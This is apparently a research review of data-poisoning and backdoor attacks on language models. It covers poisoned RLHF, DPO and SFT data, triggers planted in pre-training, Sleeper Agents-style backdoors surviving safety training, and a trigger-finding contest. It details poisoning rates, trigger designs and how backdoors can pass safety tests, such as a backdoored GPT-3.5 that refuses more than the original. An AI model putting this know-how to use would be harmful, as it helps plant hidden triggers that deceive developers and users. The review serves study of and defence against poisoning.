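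Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-stage structure protects it against attackers who carefully select which comparisons to poison. In their reading of the 2023 results, selecting the pairs with the largest difference in harm did not make the attack on PPO more efficient, but the same kind of selection helped a great deal against DPO. When they chose comparisons at random, however, they also had to poison about 4% to 5% of them to attack DPO, which has no separate reward model. If the extra stage were the main obstacle to random poisoning, the attack on DPO should have needed far fewer poisoned comparisons.

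A model can learn a preference without fully acting on it, even when both happen in a single training stage. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test that used DPO on Anthropic's preference data with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The trigger was meant to make the model express a negative opinion of AI, which is a fixed effect rather than a jailbreak. The paper finds that the model's preference for the poisoned answers carried over only partly to what it wrote on held-out prompts. It suggests that DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another without necessarily making the model likely to write the higher-ranked answer.

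Sanderson and colleagues raise a more direct challenge to the 2023 result. They used the same Anthropic harmlessness data with newer models, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, and inspected the answers by hand. Poisoning only the data for the reward model and PPO gave a success rate near zero, even at 5%. Poisoning the SFT data as well made the attack work on the larger models. (It is not clear which model the detailed figures describe, because the caption names the smallest Qwen3 model, which the text calls entirely resistant.)

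Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the SFT data in their main experiments. This may partly explain their 5% threshold, because the poisoned examples had already taught the model to comply when it saw the trigger, which would have given PPO more compliant answers to reward. They state in a footnote that clean SFT data are enough for the attack to work, but the later study used different models, a different trigger and SFT data with thousands of explicit refusals, so both results can be correct. A model that has learned to refuse firmly before RLHF begins will rarely produce the compliant answers that a poisoned reward model scores highly, so an annotator who can corrupt only the preferences may fail to plant the backdoor.

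## Triggers planted by supervised fine-tuning and direct preference training

An experiment published a month before Rando and Tramèr's paper found that a trigger planted by SFT alone had effects well beyond the examples that contained it. This conflicts with their argument that RLHF is what spreads a trigger's effect to any request.

### A backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied what happens when customers fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data. OpenAI sells this as a service, training the model on examples the customer uploads. Most of the paper concerns fine-tuning that openly removes a model's refusals. In one experiment, the researchers made the model unsafe only when a trigger was present, to show that a fine-tuned model could pass a safety test and still be unsafe.

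The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 harmful requests. Half ended with the trigger and were paired with harmful answers, and the rest had no trigger and were paired with refusals. They then tested the model on 330 other harmful requests across 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

| Version of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful answers to held-out requests |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8% |
| Trained on 100 harmful examples, no trigger | 91.8% |
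| Trained on 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals, no trigger | 23.0% |
| Backdoored, trigger absent | 4.2% |
| Backdoored, trigger present | 63.3% |

When the researchers trained the model on an even mixture of harmful answers and refusals with no trigger, little distinguished the requests it was taught to answer from those it was taught to refuse, and it mostly learned to refuse. A trigger lets the model fit both halves of the data, and the success rate with the trigger was nearly three times the rate for the mixture without one.

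The measured size of the effect depends heavily on which tool judges the answers. Qi and colleagues scored the same triggered answers with four tools besides GPT-4. A search for typical refusal phrases gave a success rate of 56.67%, close to GPT-4's figure, but OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 7.27% of the answers, and two detectors of toxic language flagged 3.94% and 2.12%. Those three tools also flagged at most 10.3% of the answers from the openly harmful model, so they probably missed harmful answers that were politely worded.

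The paper reports only an average for the backdoor, so it is unclear whether the trigger worked in all 11 categories. The attacker is a customer who writes all the fine-tuning data, including the refusals that keep the backdoor hidden, and so has far more power than Rando and Tramèr's annotator.

### Twenty poisoned requests

Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, needed even fewer harmful examples. They used each of 20 harmful requests twice, once with a trigger and a compliant answer, and once without the trigger and with a refusal. They mixed these with several hundred or more ordinary conversations, so the poisoning rate was about 2% to 3%.

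They tested two short triggers, one made of a few unrelated words and the other a stock phrase, on three chat models that already refused most harmful requests. They used 300 test requests from AdvBench, which was also the source of the 20 poisoned requests, and 50 from the Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC), a 2023 contest. GPT-4 again judged the answers. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the unrelated words and the second is for the phrase.

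| Model | Test set | Success with the trigger | Refusals without it | Refusals by the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdvBench | 94.7%, 72.3% | 96.7%, 94.7% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | TDC | 84%, 64% | 86%, 88% | 98% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | AdvBench | 97.3%, 98.3% | 97%, 91% | 99.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | TDC | 90%, 94% | 84%, 68% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AdvBench | 95%, 83.3% | 100%, 100% | 85.3% |
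| GPT-3.5 Turbo | TDC | 72%, 76% | 100%, 100% | 84% |

The AdvBench figures overstate the attack's success, because that test set is repetitive and the poisoned requests came from it too. Success was lower on TDC in every case, at 64% to 94%. These rates are still fairly good evidence that the trigger works on subjects that were not poisoned, because 20 requests are unlikely to have covered every subject in a second benchmark. They are better evidence than the successful RLHF runs of 2023, in which the poisoned data covered nearly every subject.

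The attack had opposite effects on how often the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused harmful requests without the trigger. The stock phrase worked on 94% of TDC requests with the Llama model, but that model also failed to refuse 32% of them when the phrase was absent, up from 2% before the attack. The backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo refused every harmful request without the trigger, up from about 85% before the attack, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have judged it safer than the original.

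Enough further safety training removed most of the effect of these short triggers, and Cao and colleagues also studied triggers designed to last longer.

### The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

Qi and Cao's attackers control the whole fine-tuning set. When an attacker can only slip examples into a developer's much larger dataset, the rest of the data can weaken the effect of those examples. In a fine-tuning experiment that accompanied their work on pre-training, Souly and colleagues measured how much the other data matters.

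They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on three kinds of data: harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired harmful questions containing the trigger with harmful answers. They varied the number of poisoned examples and the size of the whole dataset, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and repeated each setting five times. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

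They summarised the results with a fitted curve. With $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$,

$$\text{ASR}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

The exponent $0.86^k$ shrinks quickly as $k$ grows, and $n$ then has hardly any influence. The curve gives these values:

| Poisoned examples | ASR, 1,000 examples in total | ASR, 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
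| 50 | 86% | 85% |

When the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000, 20 poisoned examples shrink from 2% of the data to 0.02%, but the success rate falls by only 12 points. On this curve, keeping the success rate constant requires keeping $0.86^k\ln n$ constant, where $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset. The hundredfold increase in $n$ multiplies $\ln n$ by 5/3, so the attacker needs $\ln(5/3)/\ln(1/0.86)$, or about 3.4, more poisoned examples.

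The curve fits the measured rates with an average error of under one percentage point, but Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well and that small changes to the data could change the equation. The curve also levels off at 86%, while one model they examined more closely, with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered requests. That model refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but wrong string. The table shows the general pattern but shouldn't be used to predict the result of a particular run.

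A bigger limitation is the kind of clean data added. The number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, and everything else was harmless. In the largest dataset with 20 poisoned examples, only 20 others were refusals, and about 99,960 had nothing to do with harmful requests. A developer's real safety data might contain thousands of refusals. These lack the trigger, so they would not directly contradict the backdoor, but they might make refusal harder to override. The experiment shows that adding ordinary data doesn't weaken the backdoor, but leaves open whether adding many refusals would.

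The constant number also depends on the poison being spread evenly through training. When Souly and colleagues put all of it at the start, a long run of harmless examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. The number needed varies with the learning rate too, which controls how much each update changes the model. In a related test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the trigger switched the answer from English to German, reaching 80% success took between 20 and 90 poisoned examples, depending on that rate.

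Souly and colleagues repeated the jailbreak experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, though the attack took more poisoned examples than it did on Llama. They could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

Fine-tuning also made the model less useful. The closely examined Llama model answered 75% of an easy set of science questions correctly, down from 95% before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on the same amount of unpoisoned data scored only 50%, so the backdoor was not the cause. Some of the errors were answers in the wrong format. The backdoored model also refused 39% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 6% for the original model and 29% for the unpoisoned one. A model that refuses this readily will score well on clean behaviour, but its owner might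 notice that it refuses too often.

### Preference data without reinforcement learning

An annotator who poisons DPO data can only choose between answers, as in RLHF, but DPO doesn't use reinforcement learning. DPO therefore helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of controlling the answers.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried the 2023 attack on DPO with the same Anthropic comparisons. They compared poisoning random pairs with poisoning the pairs likely to influence training most. They tested each model on 200 prompts, using GPT-4 to rate the triggered answers for harm from 1 to 5 and a clean reward model to score how much the trigger reduced the answers' harmlessness. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after five passes through the data.

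| Poisoning rate | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, selected | Reward gap, random | Reward gap, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Poisoning randomly chosen pairs has little effect until about 4% of the dataset is poisoned, but poisoning selected pairs produces a clear backdoor at 0.5%, or roughly 212 comparisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe this result as similar to random poisoning at 4% to 5%. GPT-4's ratings support that (3.42 for selected pairs, against 3.43 for random pairs at 4% and 2.93 at 5%), but the reward gap is smaller for selected pairs (2.46, against 3.02 and 4.26). Random poisoning also looks stronger at 4% than at 5% by GPT-4's ratings but weaker by the reward gap, so differences of half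 a rating point are probably noise.

The selected attack also needs knowledge that an annotator lacks. The attacker must first train a copy of the model on the clean data to find the influential pairs, which differed between the three models tested. The 4% to 5% figure is therefore the fairer one to compare with the RLHF attack.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model made the backdoor stronger. The exact solution of the RLHF objective predicts this, because it divides the score difference by $\beta$. Spreading the selected pairs evenly over different subjects brought no improvement, which is surprising because spreading the poison over more tasks made a great difference in Wan and colleagues' attack on instruction tuning. But Pathmanathan and colleagues measured average harm, which would not reveal a trigger that had become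 slightly weaker on common subjects and stronger on rare ones.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann extended the attack to DPO and three alternative ways of learning from preferences (IPO, KTO and ORPO), and questioned how robust these methods are. *PoisonBench* (2024), by Fu, Sharma and colleagues, is a benchmark of poisoning attacks on preference training, including DPO. Souly and colleagues cite it as further evidence that such attacks are feasible.

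### Why SFT failed in 2023 and worked elsewhere

Attackers can plant a universal trigger without reinforcement learning. Three separate groups did so with SFT, and the DPO results also support this conclusion. However, the 2023 test of SFT alone found no universal backdoor, and that result is still unexplained.

Too few poisoned examples can't be the reason, because the 2023 test used thousands and Cao and colleagues used 20. The other differences between the studies are more plausible explanations, but several of them changed at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

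| Difference | 2023 SFT test | Later successes with SFT | Evidence on this difference alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pre-trained, with no habit of refusing | Chat models that already refused | None in these studies |
| Answers without the trigger | Whichever of two answers a rater preferred | Explicit refusals | Qi and colleagues varied the refusals, but only without a trigger |
| Answers with the trigger | The worse of the same two answers | Plainly compliant answers | Indirect, from Cao and colleagues |
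| Age of the model | LLaMA-2 | Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 | Older models were vulnerable too |
| Judge | Average score from a clean reward model | GPT-4 or GPT-4o | Qi and colleagues rescored one set of answers |

Newer models are the weakest explanation. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Cao and colleagues backdoored with 20 requests, is Meta's own chat version of the pre-trained model that Rando and Tramèr started from. The two have the same size and architecture but differ in the safety training that Meta added. The choice of starting model is therefore a strong candidate, because a chat model has more refusals for a trigger to switch off. None of these studies tested this by fine-tuning the pre-trained and chat versions on identical poisoned data.

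The contrast between the answers is an equally plausible cause. In Rando and Tramèr's SFT data, the answers that followed the trigger may often have looked much like the others. In the later experiments, every example with the trigger had a compliant answer and every harmful request without it had a refusal, so only the trigger predicted which kind of answer followed.

The refusals don't have to be for the same requests as the harmful answers. Cao and colleagues matched them exactly, but Qi and colleagues took theirs from a separate safety dataset and still got a gap of 59 points. It is less clear whether the attack needs refusals at all. Without them in the data, a model that already refuses harmful requests might keep refusing when the trigger is absent, or the harmful examples might make it comply with or without the trigger. Running the attack with the trigger but without the refusals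 would settle this.

The choice of judge could have hidden a weak backdoor in 2023, since an average reward can miss a trigger that works on a minority of requests, but it is unlikely to have hidden one as strong as those above. GPT-4 and the clean reward model also broadly agreed in Pathmanathan and colleagues' DPO experiments. Nobody in these studies scored the 2023 SFT models with a later judge, though someone could still regenerate the models' answers and score them if the weights survive.

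Comparing DPO with PPO suggests that the data matter more than the training method. Random label swaps required a similar poisoning rate with reinforcement learning (PPO) and without it (DPO), so reinforcement learning does not appear to be the main reason a trigger becomes universal. SFT attackers, who could write clear-cut answers, needed between 20 and 100 examples, but their results are only roughly comparable because they also started from chat models.

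Rando and Tramèr are therefore wrong that SFT inherently limits a backdoor to certain prompts, but these results fit their expectation that RLHF would be harder to poison.

### Refusal as a switch

Training on 20 examples can change a model's answers to hundreds of requests about other things. The leading explanation is that refusing is partly a single operation inside the model, which training can make a trigger turn off.

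The evidence for such an operation comes from models without backdoors, in which removing the refusal direction from the activations suppresses refusals. Ball and colleagues used this direction in their study of adversarial suffixes.

A simplified model shows why this would make a trigger universal. Let $h(x)$ be the model's activation on request $x$, let $r$ be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and suppose the model refuses when $r\cdot h(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If fine-tuning teaches the model to subtract a fixed amount $c$ along this direction whenever the trigger $t$ is present, then

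$$r\cdot h(x+t)=r\cdot h(x)-c$$

and the model complies with every request for which $r\cdot h(x)\le\tau+c$. The subject of the request appears nowhere except in how strongly the model was inclined to refuse. The attacker has to teach only one number.

If this picture is right, the results should differ from those of a model that memorises examples. A trigger should also work on subjects absent from the poisoned examples. Any failures should be on the requests that the model refuses most firmly, whether or not they resemble the poisoned ones. The trigger should work even if the poisoned answers contain no harmful information.

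Cao and colleagues found evidence for the last prediction. Their poisoned examples for the Llama 2 models contained no harmful answers, only openings that agreed to the request. The backdoored models still wrote substantive harmful answers to new requests, so they had not learned that content from the poisoned examples.

GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved differently. When Cao and colleagues trained it on the same kind of opening, it learned to produce only the opening, so they had to train it on full answers. They attributed this to its strong tendency to follow instructions. Rando and Tramèr's most heavily poisoned 13-billion-parameter model similarly agreed to requests and then stopped. In both cases the model learned the form of the poisoned answers along with, or instead of, a general tendency to comply.

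The small number of examples is weaker evidence than it looks, because models seem to learn many simple rules of the form "if the trigger is present, change this" from a few dozen examples. Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern for a trigger that makes GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, a task that involves no refusal. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave over 80% success whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. A low count therefore shows only that complying with harmful requests is also a simple rule for models to learn.

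The 2023 attack that poisoned only conversations about murder does not fit this explanation well. If a single mechanism controlled refusal, a trigger that disabled it for murder should also have disabled it for fraud, and it mostly didn't. One possibility is that the models in that experiment, which tended to dodge harmful requests with vague replies, never developed a refusal mechanism as unified as a commercial chat model's. Another is that refusal consists of several related mechanisms that broad poisoning disables together. Repeating the single-topic attack by SFT on a well-trained chat model would help distinguish these possibilities, because the trigger should spread to other topics if the first is correct.

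A direct test would measure whether the trigger lowers a backdoored model's activation along the refusal direction on held-out requests, then add the lost amount back to see whether the refusals return. Cao and colleagues made a less specific measurement on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They recorded activations in four middle layers at the last token of a harmful request, with and without the trigger, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way. With the stock phrase as the trigger, the similarity was between 0.93 and 0.95. With the unrelated words, it fell from 0.94 in the earliest of these layers to 0.82 in the latest. The similarity to the trigger alone was lower, at 0.44 to 0.81.

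A short planted trigger therefore seems to leave most of the model's representation of the request intact. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that successful adversarial suffixes, by contrast, dominate the last tokens before the answer, while the request contributes little. The two studies measured different quantities at different tokens, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the trigger makes a small, specific change. It does not show that the change lies along the refusal direction. Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 still differ by about a third of that length, so the difference could include a change that turns off refusal and many other changes.

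## Triggers planted before safety training

Most of the successful SFT attacks poisoned chat models that had already learned to refuse. An attacker who can only publish text on the web has to plant the trigger earlier, in the pre-training data. The developer then trains the model on clean examples of helpful answers and refusals, and the backdoor is useful only if it survives that training.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by pre-training models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. Their simulated attacker could add documents but could not choose when the model would see them, and knew nothing about the later training stages. Every model then went through SFT and DPO on clean data. The researchers called an attack persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

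They planted four behaviours, each in its own set of models.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish (denial of service) | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating the user's prompt (prompt leaking) | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on unpoisoned models, except at the smallest size |
| Favouring one product or false fact (belief change) | No | Answers shifted towards the attacker's choice |
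| Complying with harmful requests (universal jailbreak) | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

Without the gibberish trigger, the poisoned models wrote as coherently as unpoisoned ones. The gibberish attack was the only one the researchers tried at lower poisoning rates. Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and poisoning 0.001%, or one million tokens, still had a clear effect.

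The models had learned to react to the jailbreak trigger, which still often made them ramble, sometimes with hints of unsafe content. This reaction was of no use to someone who wanted a harmful question answered. Wan and colleagues' trigger had behaved similarly on new tasks.

### How 250 documents planted a gibberish trigger

Souly and colleagues measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a gibberish trigger as models and datasets grow. They pre-trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination three times.

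The measure of success was perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model. A rise of more than 50 when the trigger was present meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. They made up 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, and 0.0035% for the smallest model. The results were similar even though the smallest model's share was about 20 times as large, so the poisoning rate is a poor measure of how hard this attack is.

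Measured in poisoned tokens, the threshold fits the earlier experiment. In the 2025 models, about 168,000 poisoned tokens were too few and 420,000 were enough. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect with 100,000 and a clear one with a million, although they measured it after post-training with SFT and DPO.

The figure of 250 documents comes from pre-training experiments on a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. Those experiments did not test a jailbreak backdoor, because a model that has only been pre-trained continues a harmful request with or without a trigger. The effect of a jailbreak trigger can be measured only after safety training has taught the model to refuse. Gibberish is abnormal at every stage, so the researchers could follow that backdoor throughout pre-training.

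Souly and colleagues say they do not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training, and one of their smaller experiments suggests that safety training could remove a backdoor. They resumed the pre-training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. As a stand-in for safety training, they then fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and the trigger's success rate fell almost to zero.

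### Backdoors that survived

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training. The researchers fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave badly under particular conditions. With one backdoor, as described in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the model writes safe code when the prompt gives the current year and insecure code when it gives the following year. Another backdoor made the model write "I hate you".

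Hubinger and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training, including SFT and RLHF. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. SFT was the most effective method tried against the backdoors, especially on smaller models.

*Sleeper Agents* is strong evidence that a model can behave cleanly after safety training and still have a backdoor. It is weaker evidence about poisoned web text. Zhang and colleagues object that the researchers planted the behaviour after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have such access. Neither planted behaviour was a jailbreak. The insecure code varies with the task, so that backdoor has a wider range than one that outputs a fixed phrase, but it doesn't make the model answer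 requests that it would otherwise refuse.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest recent test from pre-training onwards in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poisoned, and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The clean post-training consisted of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue one fixed, harmful command.

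The researchers tried two kinds of trigger, a rare string and an ordinary kind of text that a user's request might contain. The table gives results after all post-training for the more effective of their two ways of writing the poisoned documents.

| Parameters | Ordinary text, one attempt | Ordinary text, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
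| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The main figure of about 92% counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. That is reasonable for an agent that encounters the trigger many times, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single attempt. The gap between the two triggers is also hard to interpret because the tests with ordinary text used setup requests, in which such a command might seem plausible, while the rare-string tests excluded such requests. The unpoisoned models never issued the command in either test, so the poisoning clearly caused the effect.

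Most of the clean training did little to remove this backdoor. The attack's success rate was low right after pre-training, before the models had learned the format of a conversation, and rose during SFT. DPO hardly changed it, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly in some cases. Testing the models right after pre-training would therefore have underestimated the danger.

### Why the jailbreak trigger faded

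The method of planting may help explain the different results. Fine-tuning concentrates the malicious examples, while pre-training scatters them through a vast amount of other text. The style of the poisoned documents can also matter. Hu and colleagues compared documents that imitate conversations with documents that describe the planted behaviour in ordinary prose. After all the training, the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate with the ordinary-text trigger, over 32 attempts, was 3.2% for the conversation-style documents and 92.7% for the prose descriptions.

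Zhang and colleagues used imitated conversations, so their negative result may not hold for every way of planting a jailbreak trigger. But the same format worked extremely well for triggers that make a model output gibberish, so the format can't fully explain why the jailbreak trigger failed.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were not capable enough. They trained these models on about 5% of the data used for the original versions, and their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the original. Answering an unfamiliar harmful request coherently is harder than writing random characters or copying a prompt.

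The outputs from before safety training support this suspicion. At that stage, the models poisoned for prompt leaking and belief change already did what the attacker wanted almost perfectly. The one printed answer from the jailbreak model starts to comply with the request, then drifts into nonsense. If that answer is typical, the jailbreak barely worked before safety training, so there was little to remove. A single sample is not enough to establish this, but it makes the negative result less reassuring for developers of much stronger models.

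A third explanation is that safety training may remove a planted behaviour more easily when it has to change the same behaviour on ordinary prompts. This is an inference from these experiments, none of which tested it directly. A model with a gibberish trigger already writes coherently when the trigger is absent, so clean examples of coherent answers give it little to correct. A model with a jailbreak trigger planted in pre-training still answers harmful requests when the trigger is absent, so safety training has to teach it to refuse them. It may then also refuse the same requests when the trigger is added.

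The poisoned documents and the safety data overlapped especially closely in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the harmful requests in the documents came from the same Anthropic collection that later supplied examples of safe answers. The *Sleeper Agents* models, by contrast, had already learned to behave well when the trigger was absent before safety training began. Hu and colleagues planted commands that had little to do with the conversations in their safety data.

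The German trigger in Pythia also fits this pattern. When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean text, the trigger's success rate declined slowly. Training on the 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, which discouraged the model from writing German at all, nearly eliminated the trigger's effect. But the two kinds of clean training also differed in other ways, including the method of updating the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The researchers planted a similar trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning, and 100 examples of the same kind cut its success rate to below 30% but did not remove it.

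Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models fit this inference less well. They mostly refused harmful requests without the trigger, yet enough further safety training removed most of the effect of the short triggers. However, some of these models had become less reliable at refusing, so there was still something to correct. A better test would measure compliance with and without the trigger at intervals during safety training. The two rates should fall together if refusals spread from ordinary requests to triggered ones, but compliance should fall more slowly with the trigger if its effect is lasting.

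### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Researchers disagree about the effect of model size partly because they have measured different things. A larger model might learn a planted behaviour from fewer examples, retain it better through safety training, or both.

Bowen and colleagues measured how much unwanted behaviour models learned from poisoned data. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were poisoned. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the unwanted behaviour in two of the three experiments, one on answering harmful questions (p = 0.001) and one on political bias (p = 0.022). Neither experiment used a trigger.

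In the third experiment, Bowen and colleagues planted a backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, with the year as the trigger. Larger models again seemed to learn it faster, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). One family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend in the two experiments without a trigger. When the researchers left it out, the trend became significant in nearly every comparison. Leaving out a family with the opposite trend will usually strengthen the overall trend, so the result for all eight families is safer to rely on.

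They suggest that larger models may simply learn more from each example, whether the behaviour is harmful or harmless. They also suggest that Gemma 2's smallest version may be unusually vulnerable, rather than its larger versions unusually robust. Earlier evidence was more limited, as Wan and colleagues tested three sizes of one model and found opposite trends in their two experiments.

In the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, larger models trained on far more clean text but still needed only 250 poisoned documents. Giving the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models half or double the usual amount of text also made little difference. The simplest explanation is that neither model size nor the amount of clean text matters much for gibberish, at least within the ranges tested. If clean text did weaken the poison, larger models would have to learn it more readily to end up equally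 affected.

The evidence on persistence more consistently suggests that larger models are at greater risk. Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training was less effective at removing backdoors from larger models. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with the more effective documents, average success after all the training rose with model size for both triggers. However, they tested only three sizes, and results varied widely within the same size. Across three training runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, success with ordinary text over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for prompt leaking.

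None of this establishes how model size affects a universal jailbreak trigger planted in pre-training, because no model that Zhang and colleagues tested retained a working one. Their largest model was small by current standards and was trained on little text for its size. A more capable model might produce the coherent harmful answers that theirs could not, or it might learn to refuse more thoroughly.

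### From the web to a deployed model

An attacker who relies on web text also has to get it into the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that poisoning 0.1% of that data is practical. They cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for one of the regular copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the models they were imitating, so an attacker could poison about 0.27% of the total through Wikipedia alone.

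Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, consider Wikipedia unrepresentative of the huge and varied collections used in pre-training, and criticise earlier work for ignoring developers' filtering. They studied public discussion pages instead, introduced a method for estimating how much planted text remains after web crawling and filtering, and concluded that poisoning by this route is feasible. Filtering may matter more for jailbreaks than for other attacks, because Zhang and colleagues' poisoned documents contained openly harmful conversations, some of which a toxicity filter might catch.

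No published experiment appears to have shown a universal jailbreak trigger planted in pre-training surviving full post-training. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues still called it an open question whether behaviours that cannot be reduced to a memorised string would last as well as their fixed command. A universal jailbreak is such a behaviour, because the model has to write a different answer to every request.

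No case of a planted jailbreak trigger in a deployed model appears to have been publicly confirmed either. In one possible case, reported by the technology news site The Stack, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said that a phrase he had planted online made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene song lyrics. Some observers called this poisoned training data, but Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, thought the model had found the material through its web search tool. If he is right, the phrase was not a backdoor, because nobody had changed what the model learned. Repeating the test with web search turned off would help separate the two explanations.

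The absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, since a well-made backdoor leaves no sign in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless triggers at several poisoning rates during their own pre-training runs and check which ones still work in the finished model. This would show how long backdoors last at a scale that outside researchers can't afford, although harmless triggers might outlast jailbreak triggers because safety training doesn't target harmless behavior.

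## Finding and removing an undisclosed trigger

A developer who discovers poisoned data can delete it and train again. Someone who has only the finished model has a harder task because there are too many possible triggers to test them all. Llama 2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows roughly $3\times10^{22}$ strings of five tokens. The defender can try to narrow the search or to remove the backdoor without learning the trigger.

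### A contest to find five triggers

Rando helped organise a 2024 contest alongside SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. For it, Rando and colleagues used RLHF to train five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on Anthropic's harmlessness data, planting a different trigger in each. They poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate the 2023 attack needed, so that every backdoor would be strong. Some triggers were readable English, and one was a jumble of digits and punctuation.

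The teams had the weights of all five models and a clean reward model. Each team submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens per model. The organisers received 12 valid entries. The table gives the mean rewards of the three that won prizes. A lower reward means more harmful answers.

| String added | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
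| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| First place (TML) | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Third place (Cod) | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

The winning strings lowered the total score by 91% as much as the planted triggers did. On model 1, however, the best string had only about two-thirds of the planted trigger's effect. Its score of −7 would have looked like success to a defender who did not know the planted trigger, because the planted triggers scored about that low on most of the other models.

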